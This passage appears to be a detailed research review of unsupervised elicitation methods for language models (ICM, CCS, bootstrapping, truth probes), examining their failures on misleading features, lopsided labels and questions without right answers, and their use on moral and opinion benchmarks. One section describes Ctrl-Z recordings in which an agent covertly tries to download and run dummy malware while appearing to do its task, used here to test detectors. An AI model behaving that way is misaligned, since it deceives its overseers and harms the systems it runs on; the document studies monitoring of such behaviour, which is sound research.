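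They suggest two causes for such over-optimization. The prior may differ slightly from what people want, for instance by giving less weight to readability. This should reduce accuracy only a little, but it can destroy readability. The unlabelled questions may also come from a narrow area that the supervised examples barely cover. This reduces accuracy more, because those examples then do little to constrain the answers.

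Besides stopping early and raising the temperature, they suggest using fewer questions. To find the right setting, someone has to tell when the answers start getting worse, which is as hard here as with ICM.

### When a coherent error wins

The search could settle on a set of labels that is coherent but false, like a conspiracy theory. Qiu and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because a theory that contradicts most of the pretraining text has a low prior probability. Their condition for success is that the true answers are more coherent than an average set drawn from the prior. This condition is too weak because the search looks for the most coherent set, and a popular misconception could be more coherent than the true answers even when they meet the condition.

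The prior also offers less protection as the number of questions grows. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.99 that the answers come from a careful source and 0.01 that they come from a dogmatic one (invented numbers). Dogmatic answers are more uniform, so the model predicts each of them with a probability of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the careful ones. The careful source starts 6.6 bits ahead, but its lead shrinks by 0.078 bits per question, so the dogmatic answers become more coherent after about 85 questions.

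In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how much pretraining favours the truth by training small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the correct solution's share of the probability the model gave to all the solutions the setup could produce, where 50% means no preference. A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a 59% share when the errors were random, but 48.8% when they all followed one false rule. With the false rule, the share stayed near 50% in models with up to 3 billion parameters.

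The model then preferred whichever system was more common. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, it preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. One false rule, which corrupted only the first step of a derivation, was at a slight disadvantage, for reasons Krestnikov could not identify. He had designed two experiments to show that the preference for correct solutions comes from compression, but neither showed this, and he withdrew the claim. He makes no claims about commercial models, and real text is far more varied than his maths problems. Still, the results are a reason for caution about a theory that relies on compressibility to favour truth.

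Language models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The panel of models in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) was unanimously wrong on six of 198 science problems, and four of these were genuine shared errors that came from a common convention or rule of thumb. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Agreement between models is different from coherence within one model, but errors shared by separately trained models are probably common in their training text, so a coherence search would probably encounter them too.

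Self-improvement has another possible explanation that doesn't depend on coherence. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* observes that models are often better at checking answers than at producing them, so a model can improve by training on the answers that pass its own checks. Here too, the model can't gain information it didn't already have, so a misconception that affects both its answers and its checks would remain.

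### Consistent fictions

Coherentism is the philosophical view that beliefs are justified by belonging to a coherent system. The old objection is that a novel can be as consistent as a history book, but that is no reason to believe it. Some coherentists reply that the system must also include observations, which a novelist can ignore. Qiu and colleagues make a similar argument for language models, with the pretraining text in the role of observations. But this text records what people wrote, including fiction and common errors.

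They also compare coherence optimization to reflective equilibrium, which the philosopher John Rawls described in 1971 as a process in which people adjust their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two agree. Philosophers disagree about whether principles and judgments may support each other or whether this is circular. Qiu and colleagues see the same disagreement in the difference between ICM, where each label supports all the others, and coherence, where earlier answers support later ones but not the reverse. The mayo pair with a probability of 0.01 illustrates the worry about circularity, since each answer is certain given the other and nothing else supports either.

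As an example of progress through coherence, the paper describes how people recognised that slavery was wrong because it conflicted with the idea of universal human rights. The conflict alone didn't determine which belief to give up, since a defender of slavery could have restored consistency by denying that the rights were universal. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether a model's knowledge and reasoning are enough to single out one equilibrium. People who start from different judgments may reach different equilibria, and a model's starting judgments depend on the text it learned from.

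## Failures on data with misleading features, lopsided labels or no right answer

Consistent labels are less likely to be correct when the data has other features they could track instead. The benchmarks on which ICM did well have few such features. Shrivastava and colleagues, who got similar results with methods that need less compute, called these conditions idealized. The training sets hold about as many true claims as false ones, every claim has a right answer, and no other common feature stands out more than correctness. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues, much the same team, built datasets that break each condition and found no method that did reliably well on any of the three kinds of data.

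### What the study compared

Canavan and colleagues consider a developer who has a base model, unlabelled examples of a hard task and labelled examples of a much easier one. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for the data with misleading features and the maths data with lopsided labels, the 70-billion-parameter version for questions with no right answer, and both for spotting malicious computer commands. The model always answers without reasoning in writing first. Each method gives every claim a truth score.

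| Method | Source of the truth score | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Log-probability of "True" minus that of "False" | None |
| Random few-shot | The same, after randomly labelled examples | None |
| Bootstrapping | The same, after examples the model labelled in earlier rounds | None |
| Golden few-shot | The same, after correctly labelled examples | Correct ones for the hard task |
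| Random probe | A random direction in the activations | None |
| CCS | The direction with the lowest CCS loss | None |
| Principal component | The direction along which contrast pairs differ most | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | A direction learned from comparisons of two numbers | Correct ones for the easy task |
| Supervised probe | A direction learned from the hard task itself | Correct ones for the hard task |

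The golden few-shot prompt and the supervised probe serve as ceilings. The unsupervised probes also got some help from correct answers that a real developer wouldn't have. The team read the activations from the layer where CCS did best on ordinary GSM8K, and for each probe it labeled as "true" whichever end of the direction gave the higher AUROC. An unsupervised probe therefore couldn't score below 0.5, so the results, if anything, understate its failures.

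ICM itself is missing from the table, because the team ran the cheaper bootstrapping in its place.

### What salience means for each kind of method

Salience is how readily a model picks up a feature when nothing tells it which feature to use. A model can have a feature that isn't salient, in which case a probe trained on labels will find it but an unsupervised probe may not. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that unsupervised probes tend to find whatever feature is most prominent.

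For the principal-component method, a feature's salience is the distance between the two halves of a contrast pair along that feature's direction. Suppose the halves lie 2 apart along the direction for truth and 3 apart along a perpendicular direction for agreement with a professor. The squared distances are 4 and 9, so the method picks the direction for agreement with the professor.

Bootstrapping can amplify a salient feature from round to round. Suppose a model's first guesses match the professor's opinion on 80% of problems and the right answer on 60% (invented numbers). These guesses become the solved examples in the next prompt. Because they match the professor's opinion more often than the right answer, a model that infers a rule from them will probably follow the professor more closely in the second round.

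Unsupervised elicitation can also fail because the concept isn't salient enough for the method to find. The ICM team lists this as a limitation in a post on Anthropic's blog and gives one person's taste in poems as an example. Canavan and colleagues study the other case, in which the model knows the concept but also knows a more salient one.

### A professor's opinion and a few exclamation marks

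For the maths experiment, the team rewrote GSM8K so that each prompt contains a problem, one correct and one incorrect solution, and the claim that the first solution is more correct than the second. They gave one of the two solutions, chosen at random, an extra feature. In one version, the prompt includes a statement that the user isn't sure but a professor gave the same answer as the chosen solution. Another version adds extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops throughout the solution, and a third rewrites it in the past or future tense.

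The professor lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. The odd punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points and the change of tense by less than 2.

Canavan and colleagues explain this ranking by salience, which is plausible but partly circular, since they measure each feature's salience only by the damage it does. A professor's answer is also normally good evidence, unlike exclamation marks, so a model that can't do a sum in its head has reason to rely on it. Here the professor is right only half the time, but a model could learn that from the data only by solving enough of the problems itself.

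The team also tried Laurito and colleagues' normalisation within clusters, which had helped CCS on film reviews accompanied by a stated opinion. It made little or no difference to CCS or the principal component on the maths problems involving a professor.

### Political leaning and toxicity

The other two datasets contain naturally occurring misleading features. LIAR contains statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has a label for factual correctness and an unrelated one for political stance. The team asked for each label separately, using the claim that the statement is politically left-wing for one and the claim that it is factually correct for the other.

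Every method correctly predicted political stance when the question was about politics. When the question was about facts, the predictions of every method except the ensembles of principal components (one of the remedies described below) still matched political stance better than factual correctness.

Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, gave a similar result with toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit, the predictions from every method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the explicitness labels.

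These results are more worrying than the one with the professor, because the team stated the intended concept plainly in the prompt. In ICM, too, only the prompt's wording ties the labels to the intended concept. However, LIAR confounds salience with difficulty. A reader can often tell from a statement's wording whether it is left-wing, but judging whether it is true takes outside knowledge that an 8-billion-parameter model may lack. Some of the failure may therefore come from missing knowledge, which no elicitation method can supply.

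Training with labels doesn't remove the problem if two features coincide in the data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined truth probes that earlier researchers had trained with labels. Nearly all of them scored below chance on a test that separated truth from compliance with instructions, which suggests they had learned to detect compliance. Probes trained on data built to separate truth from such features did much better, but building that data requires labels and a list of the features that could mislead the probe.

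### Training on wrong answers only

A developer without labels can't know whether a dataset is balanced. In theory, a lopsided one should be fatal for methods that subtract the average from each half of the contrast pairs. Let $s_i = \theta^\top(\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-))$ be the truth score of training example $i$ along some direction $\theta$. After the subtraction, these scores average zero for every $\theta$. If all the training solutions are wrong, a probe trained with labels has to push all the scores the same way, and for any convex loss $\ell$, such as the usual cross-entropy,

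$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(s_i) \;\ge\; \ell\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\Big) = \ell(0).$$

The probe can do no better than score every solution zero, so it learns nothing even though its labels are correct. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues make a related argument about telling the "yes" texts from the "no" texts in their forum post summarising the study.

The experiment partly contradicted this expectation. The team varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training data from 0% to 100% and measured how well each method then ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. CCS and the principal component did much worse with only correct solutions than on balanced data, as expected, but they did as well or better with only incorrect solutions.

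Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. The inequality doesn't rule it out, because neither method fits a convex loss to labels. Both rely on how the examples differ from one another, and wrong solutions may differ in how obviously wrong they are. Suppose a glaring mistake sits at −1.5 along the truth direction and a subtle one at −0.5. Subtracting the average of −1 leaves −0.5 and +0.5, so the two still differ along that direction. If correct solutions are all correct to about the same degree, subtracting their average leaves almost nothing. This is only a guess, and even if it is right, it doesn't help developers much, because real data is more likely to be mostly correct or mostly safe.

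### Rare malicious commands

For a more realistic test, the team used recordings from an earlier study of AI agents called Ctrl-Z, in which GPT-4o mini works on system administration tasks by typing commands. In some runs it tries to do the task, and in others it tries to download and run a dummy malware file while seeming to do the task. The team kept 3,438 sequences of ten commands, about two-thirds of them safe, and put no task in both the training and the test data. They trained on separate sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe.

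When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe with the 70-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC above 0.75, scoring 0.87. The probe was trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, so the make-up of the command data couldn't affect it. With the 8-billion-parameter model it scored 0.67, although CCS reached 0.75 with balanced training data. A truth direction learned from arithmetic apparently carried over to computer security only in the larger model, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

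Several unsupervised methods did poorly even on the balanced data. According to the forum post, the cause was salient features such as length. In the paper's data, safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths. This fits the explanation, because if sequences of both kinds vary a lot in length, a method can sort them by length and learn nothing about safety.

In 58% of the safe sequences, and none of the malicious ones, a weaker model had written at least one of the commands. A method could therefore gain accuracy by recognising the weaker model's style, which makes the low scores look worse. On the other hand, the prompt used Llama's chat-format markers, which may have lowered the prompting methods' scores because the model had no assistant training.

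### What a few labels can do about rare cases

Lopsided data is much less of a problem when labels are available. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on 1 to 10 confirmed examples of the rare class. They compared balanced training sets with lopsided ones that included every available example of the common class (1,750 ordinary emails for spam detection and 340 honest answers for a benchmark of lying under pressure). Averaged over the five best kinds of probe, the lopsided sets raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. This advantage almost disappeared with 50 to 150 confirmed examples.

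Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write extra spam based on the real examples. Doubling the rare class this way helped about as much as doubling the real examples, but multiplying it by ten or twenty made the probes worse. They note that spam is an easy concept for a language model. They also kept only emails the model already classified correctly when asked, so the experiment tested whether a probe can find a concept the model can already apply.

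Unsupervised elicitation has no confirmed examples to use for balancing a dataset. Canavan and colleagues suggest guessing the labels with a crude classifier, such as zero-shot prompting, and then resampling to balance the guesses. When one class is rare, the resampled data can still be far from balanced. Suppose 1% of 10,000 sequences are malicious and the classifier flags 80% of the malicious ones and 10% of the safe ones (invented rates). It flags 80 malicious sequences and 990 safe ones. A training set drawn half from the flagged sequences and half from the rest would still be only about 4% malicious. Canavan and colleagues add that misleading features and unanswerable questions could also spoil the crude labels.

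### Confidence about questions with no right answer

Some questions in any large dataset will be too hard for the model or will have no correct answer. To simulate this, the team mixed GSM8K solutions with liberal and conservative political opinions, which GPT-4o mini helped phrase as answers to questions. One opinion, for example, is that people should have a right to bear arms as part of their personal liberty. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores and political opinions scores in between.

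AUROC on the maths alone doesn't show whether a method does this, so the team added a measure of relative confidence. Let $G$ be the scores on maths, $P$ the scores on political claims, and $X$ an equal mixture of the two. Then

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(X) = \tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2,$$

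where $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are the average scores. The measure gives the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences among the maths solutions. The first three rows below assume that correct solutions score +3 and incorrect ones −3.

| Invented scores on political claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| All +3 | 67% |
| Half +3, half −3 | 50% |
| All about 10 points away from every maths score (variance 1 in each group) | 2% |

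No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on maths. If the two averages are equal, a value below 60% means that the spread of scores on political claims is more than 80% of the spread on maths. The measure also misses one kind of failure, because a method that confidently marked every political claim true would score 67% (second row), higher than any of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods.

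The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly learned to tell maths from politics. Bootstrapping ranked the maths solutions well but treated the political claims as ordinary facts, and according to the forum post it marked all the liberal answers correct. The supervised probe, trained to score political claims at 0.5, worked as intended, so the activations contain enough information to distinguish the two kinds of claim.

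The result follows fairly directly from the objectives. The confidence term in the CCS loss penalises a probe for answering 0.5, whatever the question. Bootstrapping has to choose "True" or "False" for each example, and its prompts present those choices as settled. In the golden few-shot prompt, the team could label the political claims "indeterminate". Canavan and colleagues admit that the mixture of maths and politics is artificial. The sharp difference between the two kinds of text probably caused some of the failures. A dataset made up only of maths problems, a tenth of them too hard for the model, would avoid that difference.

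### Combining predictors and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues hoped that a search might find several salient features, including truth, so that combining many predictors would work better than using any single one. They also hoped that labels from an easy task could improve results by ruling out the wrong features.

The combined predictor adds up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, which are either random directions or the leading principal components. The version without labels adds the probes one at a time, reversing the sign of any probe that disagrees with the running total on more than half of the training examples. This keeps probes from cancelling each other out, so if many directions carry some political leaning, their contributions add up.

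In the version with easy labels, each probe's weight depends on its AUROC on the number comparisons:

$$w_k \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\text{AUROC}_k - 0.5}{0.1}\right).$$

A probe for political leaning should score about 0.5 on number comparisons. A probe for truth might score 0.9, which would give it $e^4$ (about 55) times the weight. But in a group of 128 where the others all score 0.5, the truth probe would supply only 30% of the total weight. The formula also gives almost no weight to a probe that scores 0.1, though with its sign reversed it would track truth as well as one that scores 0.9. A probe for a feature that coincides with truth on easy questions, such as what most people would say, keeps its full weight.

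A simpler combination trains a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard data plus an ordinary supervised loss for the easy data.

These remedies helped in some cases. Ensembles of principal components were the only methods that didn't follow political leaning on LIAR, but on Civil Comments they followed toxicity, as most other methods did. On the mixture of maths and politics, the ensemble of principal components weighted by easy labels ranked even the maths solutions poorly. With mostly safe commands, only the plain easy-to-hard probe beat 0.75, so every method that combined easy labels with the unlabelled commands did worse than easy labels alone did with the larger model. The team also rescaled the probes to stop a few wide-ranging ones from dominating, but this made the ensembles worse on the problems with a professor.

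A later method with the same ingredients did much better on easier data. In the automated research project by Wen and colleagues, AI agents devised a procedure that trains a CCS probe, uses a weaker model's labels to decide which end of the probe's output means "true", and gives more weight to training examples on which the probe and the weaker model agree. It then fine-tunes the strong model and averages 16 runs. On chat preferences it recovered 93% of the performance gap. But the project's coding data had equal numbers of true and false labels at every difficulty level, and the researchers had tried to remove exploitable patterns, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on messier data.

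The agents still found patterns the researchers had missed. The most frequent answer to a maths problem was often correct, and the agents could sort coding solutions by which model had written them and work out which models were more reliable. Methods that used such patterns also did well on test sets from different sources, so testing on new data didn't reveal that they relied on them.

### Would ICM do better?

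*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* treats bootstrapping and ICM as two ways of pursuing roughly the same goal, which is a reason to expect similar failures. The ICM score itself gives a stronger reason. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that we score labels for 256 claims from the version of GSM8K with a professor. If the labels follow the professor, the model might predict each one from the others with a probability of 0.99, so mutual predictability is 256 × ln 0.99, or about −2.6. If the labels are correct, the model has to do the arithmetic without writing out the steps, and at a probability of 0.75 per label the total is about −74. The professor's opinions also break no logical rule, since he never endorses both solutions, so only the words "more correct" count against them.

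The other two problems look similar. No logical rule links one sequence of commands to another, so ICM could mark them all safe. That labelling would be highly predictable, since 99% of them are safe. Labelling a political claim at random lowers the score by about 0.69, whereas a rule that marks every liberal answer "True" makes each label easier to predict. A coherence search would therefore tend to favour one political side.

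ICM's results on TruthfulQA are some evidence against these failures. Popular misconceptions are salient false answers, but ICM did well even without the leaked answer key. Mahbub and colleagues also report that predictions made with ICM's labels were well calibrated on survey opinions, although those questions have a right answer, which is what a group of people said. Bootstrapping was the only method that followed the prompt on Civil Comments, so methods that label by prompting may respond to the wording better than probes do.

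The study also leaves out fine-tuning on the labels, which produced most of ICM's main results. Given the stress tests, ICM is likely to fail in similar ways, especially when the prompt contains a salient opinion, but nobody has published an experiment that checks this. The search time is not a good reason to skip it, since 256 claims took only hours.

### Failures that nobody sees

The team could detect these failures only because it had the correct answers. Those answers aren't available in the intended uses, such as looking for AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Canavan and colleagues warn that a faulty method could then go unnoticed until it fails catastrophically.

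Without correct labels, the remaining signals tend to look good even when a method has found the wrong feature. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had very low loss but near-chance accuracy, and the CCS probes that tracked Alice's opinion agreed with one another more than those that tracked a random word. ICM would score labels that followed the professor higher than correct ones. Testing on held-out data from the same source doesn't reveal the problem either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) analyses probes trained on cases where the true answer is also the answer the context prescribes. Such a probe can pass every check on similar data whether it measures the true answer or the prescribed one, and only cases where the two differ can show which.

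The LIAR experiment suggests a partial check that needs no ground-truth labels. A developer can run the method on the same data for two unrelated concepts, such as factual correctness and political stance. The two sets of labels should agree about half the time. If they agree almost always or almost never, the method is probably splitting the data the same way whatever the question. This check catches only rival features that someone has thought to ask about, and people may be unable to name the feature that is salient to a more capable model.

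Wen has argued that elicitation and scalable oversight are distinct problems, and as research problems they are, but a developer who can't check the answers can't tell whether elicitation worked.

Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on datasets that reproduce the difficulties of the intended use. Developers could overfit to these datasets too. A reader commenting on the post by Shrivastava and colleagues worried that people would settle for the smallest fix that passes the latest benchmark, such as adding a few thousand training examples about the known weakness. The team replied that a method that solved 90% of the problem would be worth using if it also worked on stress tests built by other people, and if its success didn't depend on ways in which the tests differ from real tasks.

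## Moral judgments and the opinions of groups

Moral verdicts and political opinions can't be checked independently of people's views, as a maths solution can, so their benchmarks use people's answers as golden labels. Accuracy then measures how often a method agrees with those people. It therefore depends on whom the researchers asked and how they reduced many answers to one.

For opinion surveys, the golden label is usually the group's most common answer. Suppose 45% of a country's respondents say "yes", 35% "no" and 20% "neither" (invented shares). A method that predicts "yes" gets full marks, even if it can't predict how the other 55% answered. Moral benchmarks often leave out disagreement. ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 short scenarios, relied on online workers in the US, Canada and the UK. It excludes ambiguous items and keeps those on which, for example, four out of five raters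 agreed. High accuracy on ETHICS therefore means agreement with the consensus among English speakers on questions where they had a consensus.

### Eliciting moral verdicts

Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether ICM can elicit moral judgments from base models. They used Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and OLMo2 (13 billion), and turned every item into a claim to mark "True" or "False".

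| Benchmark | Example | Source of the verdict | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm Bank | It's polite to quit a job with no notice | Crowdsourced judgments, about 1.7 million in all | 2,024 |
| ETHICS | Feeding the neighbour's dog expired meat was clearly wrong | Raters who largely agreed | 4,096 (2,024 according to the text) |
| Rights statements | Women have the right to equal pay | The Universal Declaration of Human Rights | 8,094 |

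On Norm Bank, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model. Without examples, the smaller Llama base model did little better than chance and the larger one reached about 75%. Llama's chat versions scored about 8 points higher than its base versions, and examples labelled by people hardly improved them. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels did slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels for three of the four models. The comparison may be uneven, because the human-label version is listed as a fine-tuned chat model, while the ICM version starts from the base model.

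On ETHICS, ICM beat every other method except fine-tuning on human labels, and fine-tuning on ICM's labels closed that gap on most tasks. The gains varied widely between moral frameworks. Accuracy on commonsense judgments rose from 65% to 86% with the smaller Llama and from 67% to 96% with Mistral. On duties and on justice, the smaller Llama rose from about 58% to 80%. On utilitarian comparisons, which ask for the better of two outcomes, the smaller Llama rose only from 52% to 60%, Mistral from 49% to 60%, and the larger Llama from 76% to 82%.

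Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei attribute the weak utilitarian results to the difficulty of weighing consequences. The prompt's wording may also contribute. In their example, the prompt asks which statement is "more useful", but the claim to be judged is that statement A is "more pleasant". Both statements describe an afternoon of hide and seek with a younger brother, who giggles in one and takes a nap without whining in the other. It is unclear whether the brother's pleasure or the babysitter's relief should count, and ICM can infer which concept to apply only from the wording.

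The two benchmarks overlap because Norm Bank includes commonsense items from ETHICS. ETHICS has been public since at least 2021, so the base models may have memorized some of its verdicts. That would make Mistral's 96% less surprising, but the study didn't test for this. The study also concludes that base models have latent moral reasoning, but they answered each claim with a single word, which shows only that they agreed with the raters.

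### The rights statements

The third benchmark combines 38 rights with 213 groups of people, such as refugees, Mormons and bald people. A model makes an error when it fails to affirm a group's right, and Alizadeh and colleagues treat these errors as a measure of social bias. Base models made errors in 12.0% of cases, chat models in 9.9% and ICM in 4.1%. ICM helped least with religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

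Each right appears both as a fact about the present ("women have the right to equal pay") and as an ideal ("women should have the right to equal pay"). All the models made fewer errors on the ideal version, and the team takes this as a sign that the models have learned people's aspirations. Another possible explanation is that the expected answer in the ideal version is always "True", according to the list of statements in the preprint by Alizadeh and colleagues, so a model that marks everything "True" makes no errors. In the present-tense version, seven of the 38 statements describe a violation, such as being held in slavery, and the same model would be wrong 18% of the time. ICM tends towards uniform labels when no rule forbids them, and here uniform labels are nearly right. If the 4.1% covers the present-tense statements, though, ICM must have recognised most of the violations.

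The present-tense statements have a worse problem, because the benchmark may count accurate answers as bias. For example, it expects "True" for the statement that people from North Korea have the right to leave any country, including their own, but a model that answers "False" may be describing North Korean law correctly. A coherence search would tend to give North Koreans the same label as everyone else, so some of the fall in errors may come from dropping accurate answers about how countries treat people.

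The preprint also contains an experiment that the conference version leaves out. The team trained a reward model in the same two stages as in the June 2025 version of the ICM paper, using ICM to label 4,000 of roughly 199,000 Norm Bank examples. This reward model was 71.3 to 75.4% accurate, close to one trained on human labels. An assistant trained with it won 71.7% of comparisons against an assistant trained with the human-label reward model. The preprint doesn't identify the judge, which makes such a large win for the slightly less accurate reward model hard to interpret.

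### From survey questions to solved examples

Mahbub and colleagues applied ICM to questions on which groups legitimately differ. They call each group whose answers the model has to predict a persona. For a survey question about equal rights for women, they write one claim for each possible answer, such as that the majority of people from Brazil would answer "should", and follow each claim with the usual "I think this Claim is". ICM then labels all of one persona's claims together. The idea is that a group's position on one issue limits its likely position on related ones.

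The wording is slightly inaccurate for questions with three options. If the most common answer has 45% support, its golden label is "True", but the claim that a majority would give it is false.

The base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters labels the claims. The chat version then gets a description of the persona, the labelled claims as solved examples, and a new question. For both surveys, the team split the questions into four parts and used three for examples and one for testing, rotating so that each part was used for testing once. One search takes 4 to 6 hours. The national survey needs four searches for each of 13 countries, which would take about nine to thirteen days if run one after another.

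| Dataset | What the model predicts | ICM's labels | Golden labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | Most common answer in each of 13 countries | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA | Most common answer among US Democrats, Republicans and Independents | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | Which of two replies a type of user prefers, such as one who wants short, factual answers | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| OvertonBench | An open-ended answer on a divisive US issue, scored from 0 to 5 | 4.29 | 4.44 |

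With only the persona's description and no examples, the chat model got 63.9% on the national survey and 69.5% on the party survey. ICM's labels therefore added about 8 and 12 points, as much as golden labels did, and the remaining differences between the two are too small to mean anything. A related George Washington University thesis, *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), reports 77.4% for ICM on Persona-Tailoring. That is 1.3 points below the 78.7% above, a larger gap than the one between either figure and its golden-label counterpart.

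Results varied widely between groups, and for a few countries the examples didn't help at all. In the US, the gains were significant for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents. ICM's labels were also less accurate for Independents, at 76% compared with about 90% for the other two groups. This fits the method's premise, since Independents have no party line that would make one answer predictable from another.

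For OvertonBench, ICM labels candidate answers written by various language models as representative of the group or not. The chat model then uses the chosen answers as examples for writing a new one, which another language model scores. Scores for Republicans rose most, from 2.80 to 3.88, even though ICM's labels for them were only 62.5% accurate. Scores for Democrats started at 4.75 and had little room to improve. Perhaps the chat model sounded more like a Democrat by default, and even flawed examples were enough to change that. The scoring model's ratings correlate well with people's (0.88), but if it has the same picture of Republicans as the chat model, it might also rate a caricature highly.

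Mahbub and colleagues report good calibration for the survey predictions, but it is good only in comparison with the chat model without examples. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.155 on the national survey and 0.167 on the party survey, compared with 0.195 and 0.206 for that model. A gap of 15 points is still large for anyone who wants to use the model's confidence.

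### Equally accurate labels that don't fit together

ICM's labels worked as well as golden ones, although they were only about 81% accurate on average across the 13 countries. To test whether the labels' coherence made up for their errors, Mahbub and colleagues randomly changed ICM's labels until they had a set with much lower coherence but the same accuracy, to within half a percentage point. They repeated this five times.

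The coherent labels did better on all four datasets. The team puts the advantage at roughly eight points on both surveys. For the national survey, however, the results they list for the four test parts give a smaller one:

| Test part | No examples | Scrambled labels | ICM's labels | Golden labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 64.6% | 68.8% | 68.5% |
| 2 | 64.8% | 64.5% | 73.0% | 70.4% |
| 3 | 64.0% | 65.8% | 65.8% | 68.0% |
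| 4 | 66.5% | 72.9% | 79.1% | 76.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 67.0% | 71.7% | 70.9% |

ICM's labels scored an average of 4.7 points higher than scrambled labels, but had no advantage in the third part. They scored eight points higher than no examples. The scrambled labels scored three points higher than no examples, so they carried some usable information, contrary to the team's claim that they carried essentially none.

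The design has the same weakness as the scrambling test in the original ICM paper. It can't show whether the chat model is responding to coherence in general or only to glaring errors that the random changes introduced, such as marking both "yes" and "no" as the majority answer to one question.

The authors conclude that the labels work mainly because they are coherent, rather than because they are accurate. Holding accuracy fixed can show that coherence matters, but not how much accuracy matters. The golden labels are better evidence on that point, since raising accuracy from about 81% to 100% gained nothing. On the national survey, ICM's labels beat golden labels when the prompt held only 20 or 30 examples. A group's real answers include some that surprise the model, and with few examples those surprises may mislead it about the group's other answers.

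### Smaller models

The team repeated everything with six models, a small and a large one each from Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (14 and 30 billion) and OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion). Each model's base version made the labels and its chat version used them. ICM's labels beat scrambled labels in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and beat golden labels in eight.

On the national survey, only the largest Llama matched golden labels. The other models mostly got between half and two thirds of the gain from golden labels. On Persona-Tailoring, the smaller model in each family gained more than the larger one, possibly because judging whether a reply is short and factual doesn't require knowledge of other countries.

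According to the main text, the smallest OLMo model did worse with ICM's labels than with no examples on three datasets. The appendix lists only two, the national survey and OvertonBench, and adds that the model was close to chance on the party survey whatever labels it got. Mahbub and colleagues conclude that ICM needs a base model that knows enough about people's values. But the model that made the labels and the model that used them were both small, so the poor results could also be partly due to the second model using the labels badly. Giving the small model labels from a larger one would test this.

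### A group's values, or what people write about the group

ICM's labels could match a survey because the base model has learned what members of a group think, or because it has learned what people in general write about that group. Mahbub and colleagues raise this issue, noting that the labels come from patterns in pretraining text, which they call "a proxy for actual human values", and that the text may be biased or incomplete, especially for regions with little presence on the internet.

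Their prompt asks for the second kind of knowledge, since "The majority of Republicans would answer" is a statement about Republicans that anyone might write. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, argue that this matters because online text rarely comes with its author's identity. When a text does mention an identity, the writer may well not share it.

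They tested this with 3,200 participants and 16 identities. Members of each group answered open questions, outsiders answered as they imagined a member would, and four chat models from 2023 answered in the role of a member. The team then used six measures to compare each model's text with the members' and outsiders' answers. On questions about what life is like for the group, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and in 16 of 24 for non-binary people. When asked about immigration, one model in the role of a person with impaired vision mentioned being unable to see the border. The pattern was weaker on questions of opinion, where the models were closer to outsiders in 27 of 48 comparisons for people with impaired vision but only 15 of 48 for White people.

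These were chat models writing free text, while ICM uses a base model's probabilities for "True" and "False". The argument about missing authorship still applies to both, because chat models and base models learn from the same kind of text.

Coherence also carries a risk, since simulated opinions can be more consistent than real ones. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) compared simulated respondents with real ones on three US surveys. Answers to unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among simulated respondents as among real ones. Simulated Democrats and Republicans were also 1.4 to 2.2 times as far apart as real ones. Political scientists have long held that most citizens form opinions issue by issue and that only the politically engaged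 hold consistent positions across issues.

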